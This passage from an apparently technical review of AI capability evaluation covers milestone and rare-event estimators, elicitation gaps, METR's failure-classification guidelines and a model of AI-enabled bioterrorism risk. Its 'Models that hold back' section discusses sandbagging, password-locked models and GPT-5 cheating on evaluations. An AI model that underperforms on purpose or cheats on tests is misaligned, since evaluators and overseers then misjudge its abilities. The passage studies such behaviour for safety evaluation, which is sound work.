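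Prepared states can also make an agent look too good, because in a real run the agent's earlier work may cause problems later. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on series of about three related software bugs. The models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when human developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs were already in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. In one series, an agent rewrote three unrelated files while fixing an early bug, and all eight tests for a later bug then failed.

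Most of the drop is irrelevant to whether milestone estimates are too high, because the 36.5% includes bugs that came after one the agent had failed to fix. A milestone estimate concerns only runs in which every earlier stage succeeded. The share of series in which the models fixed every bug fell much less, from 20% to 17%.

Multiplication also treats a failed stage as final, although an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent makes a mistake in 3% of its steps. Its chance of taking 100 steps without a mistake is below 5%. But if, at each step after a mistake, the agent has a 50% chance of repairing the damage and a 5% chance of making it permanent, its chance of avoiding permanent damage for all 100 steps is 77%. Real agents may recover much less often. In *FeatureArc*, only 14 of the 525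 runs with a failed stage went on to pass the check on the whole chain.

The errors can therefore go either way, and Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose reporting them as a number in their own right:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success rate / observed success rate).

If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the predicted rate for completing all four is 41%. If it actually completes them only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41. A negative residual means that the agent does better in complete runs than predicted from the separate stages, which is the more worrying error for dangerous tasks. The residual for Højmark's scavenger hunt is −0.70 under outcome grading.

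Peng and colleagues recommend fixing the stages before the test and repeating the calculation with other reasonable ways of dividing the task. If the residual is positive for some divisions and negative for others, evaluators should report the whole range. Repeating the calculation would also expose a bound that someone had lowered by adding milestones, but it doesn't help when every complete run fails, because the observed rate is then zero and the residual has no finite value. Evaluators can therefore check the milestone method directly only on tasks that the model completes often enough for them to estimate its success rate without the method.

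### Older methods for rare events

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the milestone method to multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on how particles pass through matter. Suppose engineers want to know how likely a river is to rise to 10 metres in a given year. They simulate 1,000 years, and the river reaches 6 metres in 100 of them. They save the state of each of those 100 simulations when it reaches 6 metres, and start 1,000 new simulations from the saved states. Of these, 50 reach 8 metres. They save those 50 states and start another 1,000 simulations from them, and 20 reach 10 metres. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000, from only 3,000 simulations.

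*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased under ideal conditions, meaning that it is right on average. The method works because new simulations start from states that earlier ones reached, and because a river can't rise to 10 metres without passing 6 and 8 on the way. A task for an AI agent has no equivalent measure of progress, so an evaluator has to guess the milestones, and the agent may complete the task without reaching them.

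Subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often structures and machines fail, multiplies in the same way but finds its new starting points differently. It makes small random changes to a case that has passed one level and keeps the changed version only if it also passes that level. Some versions set the levels during the calculation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one that scores all the current cases, discards the lowest-scoring ones and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) adds a variant in which each case carries a weight that records how much probability it represents.

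Højmark's team came closer to splitting than DeepMind had, because they restarted the agent from its own successes, whereas DeepMind used human-written solutions. This causes a problem when few attempts pass. In the script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with solutions that looked poor, and every attempt at the second milestone started from one of them. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above the 1% they had measured under strict grading.

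The milestone method thus trades random error for bias, which more data does not reduce. More attempts narrow the interval around a milestone estimate, but if the agent has other routes, the interval narrows around the wrong number. In the scavenger hunt, thousands of attempts per milestone would have given a precise estimate of about 40% for an agent that succeeds about 80% of the time.

### Changing the odds and correcting for it

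Importance sampling makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a researcher might alter the system so that it happens half the time, and then count each occurrence as 1/500 of an event. In general, each result x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p is its probability in the original system and q its probability in the altered one. With the right weights, the estimate is right on average.

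Expert best-of-N is a form of importance sampling in which the expert's choices alter what is sampled. Højmark and colleagues point out that its weights are wrong. If almost every continuation would help, the expert changes almost nothing, so the weight should be close to 1, but the method never gives a step more than 1/2. It could also overweight a step. If only one continuation in 1,000 would help, and it happens to be first on the list, the step still counts as 1/2.

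The same researchers tried a more sensible rule, in which the expert counts how many of ten continuations would help. If three would, the step gets a probability of about 30%. In their test, the rule gave 98% for the doubling task and 36% for the Secret Santa puzzle, close to the 96% and 38% measured under strict grading. But it gave 24% for the freon task, which the agent completed 91% of the time when only the outcome counted. The rule assumes that a continuation the expert rejects can never lead to success, so it misses successes in which the agent recovers or takes a route the expert hasn't thought of.

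Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, automate the alteration. They adjust a language model's weights to make the rare output more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. They then sample from the altered model and correct each output by the ratio of its probabilities in the two models. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of output, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and had independent estimates of those probabilities for comparison.

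In the simplest tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token. For tokens with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the model. With GPT-2, an old and very small model, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These estimates are crude, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly not have included the event at all.

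Applying this to an agent's run would be much harder. The correction multiplies together one ratio per token, so if the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. A few samples then dominate the estimate, and an agent may produce far more than 1,000 tokens in one run. The larger of the two models Yang and colleagues tested had only 2.6 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

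The altered model may also learn only one way of producing the rare output. Most samples will then include no outputs produced in other ways, and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by monitoring how evenly the weights are spread, but this check can only use outputs that the altered model produces.

Subset simulation needs no access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often random prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. They start with a batch of prompts, keep those that produce the worst answers, make small changes to them, and repeat. If each round kept the worst tenth, and 40 of 100 prompts crossed the final threshold after three rounds, the estimate would be 0.1³ × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. They tested twelve models,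 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

The method suits this problem because an answer must reach 5,000 words before it can reach 10,000. The resulting probability applies only to the artificial set of prompts that the researchers define, and they warn against treating it as a rate in ordinary use.

Neither team tested an agent on a long task. Splitting looks like the more promising method for long tasks. Evaluators often run agents inside software containers, whose contents they can save and restore, so they could copy promising runs and continue them from the saved point. But they lack a score for how close a run is to success by any route, including unplanned ones. The ideal score would be the probability that the run eventually succeeds. But as Yang and colleagues observe, the value of that score before the first token is the probability the evaluator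 set out to estimate.

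## 2023 to 2025: how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's abilities

The estimators described so far all treat the agent as fixed. A thousand runs can measure precisely how often a badly built agent succeeds, but a better agent built later around the same model may succeed far more often. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would achieve with more work.

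A developer that hopes to release a model has a reason not to try too hard, because weak effort makes the model look safer.

### Ways to raise a score

The easiest technique is to change the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or by including a few solved examples. Evaluators can add tools, such as a web browser, or a scaffold that splits a task into parts and assigns the parts to several copies of the model. They can also have the model produce many answers, then select one by majority vote or by using a second model to grade them. Finally, they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples.

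Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques on a common scale:

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C,

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what it would take to train a model that does equally well without the technique. For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain was therefore more than 20.

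| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 1 |
| An agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 |

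"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. For most of them, getting the same improvement from more training would have taken over five times the compute. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a group that cannot afford to train a leading model can still improve one.

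These gains don't carry over from one task to another. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single one. The techniques are also old, and developers now build several into their models before release.

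Refusals are a separate obstacle. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that anyone who steals a model, or downloads one with public weights, can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. To measure the worst case, an evaluator therefore needs a version that doesn't refuse, like the one OpenAI gave the experts in its first biology trial.

### How much was left to find in GPT-4

METR (2024), a non-profit group that tests whether AI agents could do serious harm on their own, tried to measure the gap directly. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small website. In the same simple scaffold, GPT-4's success rate was 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30% in the version released in June 2023. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

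METR then tried to improve on the June version. It gave the agent better tools and had it generate eight possible actions at each step, and a model trained on human ratings picked the best one. The success rate rose to 38%. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it competently.

The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but the true gain could still be large. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval from about zero to 16 points. METR also had only limited access for fine-tuning and left many obvious techniques untried. Its tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to train GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy improvements on them.

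A poorly built scaffold can also make a model perform worse. The same model scored noticeably lower with versions of AutoGPT and ReAct, two well-known public scaffolds, than with METR's simplest scaffold.

The gap may have shrunk since then. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that developers now bring out much more of a model's ability themselves through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. This is plausible for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The commenter accepts that the gap may still be larger for messier tasks, and many hazardous tasks are messy.

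### Sorting the failures

Evaluators cannot try every possible improvement before a release. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what abilities a moderate effort would bring out, without doing all of that work. The evaluator does some basic work on the agent, studies its remaining failures, and adjusts the estimate for those that look easy to fix.

The basic work includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best available scaffold. Evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks, the development set, and measure it on another, the test set. If they used the same tasks for both, they might tune the agent to the quirks of those tasks and overstate its ability. They then sort the failures into three groups:

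- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model refuses, a bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the agent submits an answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and let it continue, or simply count it as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, for instance. Evaluators try to reduce these on the development set, but any that occur on the test set count as failures.
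- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, while one that checks less will make more mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can treat these as spurious, or fix the main ones on the development set and count the rest as failures.

A failure counts as spurious if the model keeps erring in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct the error. Evaluators can stop work on the development set when they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either all the major types of failure or the five most important types.

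The guidelines also list warning signs. A low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a success on a very hard task may be a lucky guess. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluators have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs spoiled by a bug, but METR treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

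At the end, the evaluators explain every failed run in a report and state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. The test in METR's accompanying protocol is whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. Ideally, another team would then try to do so.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still refers evaluators of agents to METR's protocol in its best-practice guide.

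The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers similar topics but gives more attention to experimental design. The institute's researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot. They check for leaks between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing, fix obvious failures, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

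### Recounting the failures

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 of 100 runs, and reviewers judge 40 of the 80 failures to be spurious. The estimated success rate depends on what they do with those 40 runs.

| Treatment of the 40 spurious failures | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20 |
| Repair them and let them continue; 4 in 10 then succeed | 36 |
| Count them all as successes | 60 |

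The invented proportions resemble those in METR's evaluation of GPT-4o. Of 152 failed runs, reviewers classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. METR then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, had the model retry that step until it produced an action without this mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten succeeded.

Counting every spurious failure as a success therefore overstates the success rate, because an agent that avoids one mistake can still make another. But the share of spurious failures that repairs would turn into successes may be higher than 4 in 10. In three of the six runs that still failed, the agent got stuck repeating itself, which the guidelines also class as spurious, so further repairs might have made some of them succeed. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for the share is 12% to 74%, which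 would put the success rate in the example between 25% and 50%. The ten runs were also not a random sample, since METR chose a mistake that was easy to repair.

Separating spurious failures from real ones matters even when the agent never succeeds. If an agent fails all 100 runs, the upper limit on its completion probability is 3.0%. If half of those failures were spurious and occurred at random, only the other 50 runs are informative about the repaired agent, and the limit rises to 5.8%.

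METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the estimate will be too high if reviewers wrongly label real failures as spurious, and too low if they label spurious failures as real or if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure. The work also takes a lot of labour and sometimes doesn't produce a usable upper bound. METR could not confidently put one on the abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview, because small changes to the scaffold had raised its scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

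### How much effort is enough?

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that evaluators could always do more to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation to do. They said evaluators should aim to measure what the model can do with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use.

The AI Security Institute also relates its experiments to kinds of attacker, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. This makes the completion probability better defined, since a hobbyist with a chat window and a government with a stolen model would have very different chances with the same system. But before a release, nobody knows how hard attackers will try. They may have years to find a technique that works, compared with weeks for evaluators, and only one attacker has to find it.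 Shah and colleagues cite other researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning.

One option is for evaluators to try harder than any likely attacker would. Shah and colleagues think that this is probably too conservative and takes effort that could improve safety more in other ways, but they give no figures for either reason. The first reason is sound when the extra effort succeeds, because the evaluator may have found a danger that no real attacker could create, and the developer may then add costly, unnecessary safeguards. It is weaker when the extra effort fails, because a model that can't do the task even with unrealistic amounts of help is about as reassuring a result as a test can give. This option is rarely available for the most powerful attackers, because few companies could outdo a determined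 government.

The remaining option is to make a moderate effort and add a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. METR's protocol adjusts the measured score for improvements that might follow, then compares the result with the threshold.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once its model reaches a success rate of 50%, and the model scores 36%. If later work could add 8 points, as in METR's experiment with GPT-4, the adjusted score is 44% and the model stays below the threshold. Adding 16 points, the top of the interval, would bring it to 52% and require the safeguards. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of margin, which is based on a few measurements of old models doing fairly easy tasks. Those measurements are no guide to a task that a model completes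 once in 10,000 runs, where later work is unlikely to add 8 points but could easily raise the success rate tenfold.

Matching the attacker's resources and adding a margin work better together than either does alone. Evaluators can use an estimate of those resources to decide how hard to try now, and the margin allows for what attackers will learn after the release. Evaluators can also check the margin later, and METR proposes doing this by comparing the projected performance with what agents built on the model eventually achieve.

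### Models that hold back

All these methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. If it is sandbagging (failing on purpose), the usual statistics are misleading. For example, if a model could complete a task in 30% of runs but deliberately failed all 299 test runs, the formula would give an upper limit of 1% on its success rate. More failed runs would lower that limit further, even though the true figure would still be 30%.

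Better prompts and tools may not help, because the model can ignore them. A developer could also alter a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability. METR gives this as one reason for evaluators to actively elicit a model's abilities instead of testing the model as they receive it.

Fine-tuning is the most promising remedy, because it changes the model itself and pushes it directly towards correct answers. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with other techniques on models that researchers had built to show certain abilities only when given a password. The researchers knew what the models could do, so they could check how much of it each technique recovered without the password, and they found that fine-tuning worked best.

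This is encouraging, but an ability that researchers have hidden may be easier to recover than one that a model withholds on its own. Fine-tuning usually needs examples of success, which are scarce for the hardest tasks. It can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had been hiding the ability. Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a company's model.

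Evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident. This approach depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of how the model reached its answer. METR expects that extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

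In the same review, evaluators caught GPT-5 cheating many times. Cheating may make a score too high rather than too low, and evaluators disagree more about how to count it than about whether it matters. According to the technology news site eWEEK (2026), METR estimated that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could handle tasks of 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

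### What papers and companies disclose

Readers can judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the evaluators only if the evaluators describe what they did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract these details from thousands of academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. Of the 3,052 papers whose full text they could assess, 36 (1.2%) reported all the settings that applied to the model, such as the prompting strategy, the tools and the scaffold. About 72% described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any.

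Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21% of the full texts on such models reported the setting, and only 2.2% of the abstracts did. The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

To show how much the settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on a programming test and apply nine downgrades in turn, which leaves 9.9%. The calculation is only an illustration, because they estimated six of the nine effects from loosely related comparisons, and the three measured ones also involve a change to an older model. Most of the papers they audited don't test dangerous capabilities. But a policymaker who reads in one of these papers that "AI" can't do something will rarely be able to tell how hard the researchers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

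AI companies' safety policies vary in how well they justify the claim that their elicitation is thorough enough to match real attackers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the published policies of twelve developers on this and other criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five developers scored zero. The ratings cover written commitments, so a company may test more or less thoroughly than its score suggests.

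The developers did worse on allowing for improvements after the test. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Anthropic takes widely available enhancements into account when it assesses a model, and Microsoft promises to test again at least every six months. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the company that affect the risk, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

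## 2025: from uplift results to the yearly risk of a biological attack

However thoroughly evaluators bring out a model's abilities, they end up with a success rate or a difference in scores, and neither is a risk. After its first biology trial, OpenAI could not say whether a gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale made an attack more likely. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, tries to supply the missing step. It asks how much the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise if a trial found that an AI model enabled more people to make a virus. (Similar calculations for cyberattacks start from benchmark scores instead of trials.)

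The report covers only attacks in which a "lone wolf" makes a known virus and releases it on purpose. A lone wolf is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation excludes states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such an AI model.

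### Six numbers multiplied together

The calculation has six parameters:

deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt. L is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. This is a longer version of frequency × probability × harm, in which A × R is the frequency, L × O × E is the probability, and D is the harm.

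Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else with enough money. The report rates the evidence as good for the number of people and the number of deaths, moderate for the practical obstacles, and poor for the other three.

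The number of people comes from American statistics on degrees and household wealth, scaled up to the world. There are about 150,000 biology PhDs, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others who could afford the equipment.

Experts disagree strongly about how many attackers could make a virus. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. A forecasting survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs, after allowing for how soon most attackers would give up. Error rates in surgery and other technical work implied a much lower figure for science graduates, about 0.02%. Righetti settles on 1% for science graduates,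 20% for biology PhDs and 0.1% for everyone else.

Someone who can make a virus in ideal conditions must still obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police. The report estimates that 67% of such people with biology PhDs would succeed, and 26% of the rest. Its summary tables mislabel these figures as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the text defines them as the share who succeed, and the calculation uses them that way. If the label were right, biology PhDs would fail far more often than novices, and about 300,000 people could carry out an attack today, instead of the report's 89,000.

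The evidence for this success rate comes mainly from past plots. In one database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 45% succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents did. Righetti argues that the rate should be higher for people who have already completed the laboratory work, since they are probably more capable and persistent than most attackers. The rate for novices is 50% in the report's text, but 26% in its tables and 33% in its summary, and the report does not explain the difference.

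The share of people who would try is even harder to estimate, because there are hardly any cases to count. Righetti includes anyone who puts in at least a month of effort, and judges that over 30 years about two people with science degrees might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, or about 0.01 per million people per year. As a rough comparison, Righetti uses assassination attempts on American presidents, which give about 0.1 per million. For science graduates, the report uses a value between these two, 0.03. It uses 0.01 for the third group and 0.3 for biology PhDs, who are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work.

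Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, relying largely on private conversations with experts. The estimated death toll is based on natural pandemics and averages 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. The largest epidemics strongly affect this average. Most of the historical estimates Righetti compares lie between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded.

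### What the AI model changes

In the main scenario, two trials have produced worrying results. One finds that the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months is 10 percentage points higher with an AI model. The other finds that graduates with the model can write an attack plan that scores 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. Teams with only the internet had averaged about 3.5. The scenario assumes nobody has yet added safeguards in response.

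Righetti specifies a small laboratory trial, with 100 participants. If each arm had 50 people and the true success rates were 1% and 11%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. Righetti also assumes that another group could replicate the finding. Replication would help to rule out a false positive, but not a missed effect.

Righetti adds the 10 points directly to L for science graduates, raising it from 1% to 11%. Righetti bases three further changes on judgement. The share of biology PhDs who could make a virus doubles to 40%, and the share in the third group rises tenfold to 1%. The share who would try doubles among graduates and others, since a better chance of success may attract more people.

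Surprisingly, the planning result does not change O. The model's advice should help people with the practical obstacles, but many of those who now get through the laboratory work would be less capable than those who managed it without AI. Righetti assumes that these two effects cancel out.

Applying the 10 points to real attackers is also not straightforward. The trial would pay participants to succeed, whereas Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who work for one month would keep going for three. That makes 10 points too high for the average attacker. But a few attackers would work for a year or more, and the trial would not measure what they could achieve with the extra time.

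### The scenario by hand

The table multiplies the report's central values, first without the AI model and then with it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Overcome practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
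| Would try, per million per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Without the AI model, the three groups together carry out 0.0079 attacks a year, or one every 126 years, and biology PhDs account for about three quarters of them. With the model, they carry out 0.0564 attacks a year, or one every 18 years, and science graduates account for most of them. A fifth of the attacks become epidemics, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.13%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from about 4,000 to 28,000 a year.

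Righetti's published results are:

| | Without the AI model (90% interval) | With it (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The probabilities almost match the hand calculation, but the deaths are only half as high.

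### Why the simulation gives fewer deaths

Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation rather than multiplying central values. The simulation drew random values and multiplied them together, repeating this 100,000 times, much as in the Bayesian version of the milestone method. The published figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of the simulated results.

A median can be far below an average when a few values are very large. In an example from Righetti's instructions to reviewers, an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (the report gives 1.4 million, apparently by mistake), although there is a 90% chance that the toll is 100,000 or less.

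If the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, but the median of the product generally doesn't. The hand calculation mixes averages and medians, because the 2.5 million deaths are an average while several of the other central values are closer to medians. Righetti models deaths with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its 90% interval runs from 100,000 to 10 million, so its median is 1 million. Replacing 2.5 million with 1 million in the hand calculation gives 1,600 deaths a year without the AI model and 11,300 with it, fairly close to the published figures.

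The report calls its medians "expected deaths", a term that normally means an average. The difference matters when weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it would save, because a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal too, the published intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI model and 58,000 with it. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion a year. Using the averages instead would give more than $400 billion.

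### The assumption that matters most

In the hand calculation, adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.16% |
| 11% of science graduates can make a virus, up from 1% | 0.47% |
| 40% of biology PhDs can, up from 20% | 0.59% |
| 1% of others can, up from 0.1% | 0.68% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.13% |

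On its own, the result the trial would measure therefore accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from assumptions about people outside the trial and about how many more people would attempt an attack.

Righetti also varied the parameters for science graduates in the simulation. When he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only the share who would try, to 1 per million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it exceeded 100,000.

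The share who would try appears to have a stronger effect only because 1 per million is about 33 times its starting value, while 10% is ten times the other factor's. The factors multiply, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect. But the share who would try is more uncertain. Its 90% interval spans a factor of 100, compared with 40 for graduates' laboratory success and 4 for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, so it contributes most to the uncertainty about whether an epidemic will happen. The severity of the epidemic, whose interval also spans a factor of 100, contributes about as much to the uncertainty about the number of deaths, and no capability test can narrow either interval.

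Righetti considers a worse scenario, in which AI or other tools also help discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but deaths reach 52,000 a year because the epidemics are deadlier.

### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) to read a draft and enter their own values. They could also overrule the calculation with a final guess. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the main scenario (90% interval: 0.1% to 3.3%). Their median estimate of yearly deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). The six specialists' median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

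The broad agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers could see Righetti's reasoning and numbers when they answered, which probably pulled their answers towards the report's, as Righetti acknowledges. Some reviewers also disagreed strongly, which the medians do not show. Their 90% intervals for the same parameter did not overlap. Three reviewers left the share who would try unchanged because they found any increase too speculative. Doing the same in the hand calculation lowers the result from 1.13% to 0.68%, close to the reviewers' median.

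### The forecasting study of July 2025

Some of Righetti's inputs came from a larger survey. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Experts gave similar estimates for several other hypothetical AI abilities.

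Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. This does not show that the risk was already 1.5%, because participants who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have imagined that AI would have many other abilities by then. The early result may also mean that the test was easier than the experts thought, or a poorer guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

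The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the organisation that ran the survey, reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against attempts to get round their refusals, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. These safeguards thus removed about nine tenths of the increase. The 1.5% in the study's abstract belongs to a different scenario from the 0.4% mentioned soon after it.

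The experts' two higher estimates are hard to reconcile. Their median estimate of the risk was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make a live virus than if there were a high score on a written test, even though the first should be far more alarming. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that the experts had a general sense that the risk would be "several times worse" and didn't calculate each estimate separately.

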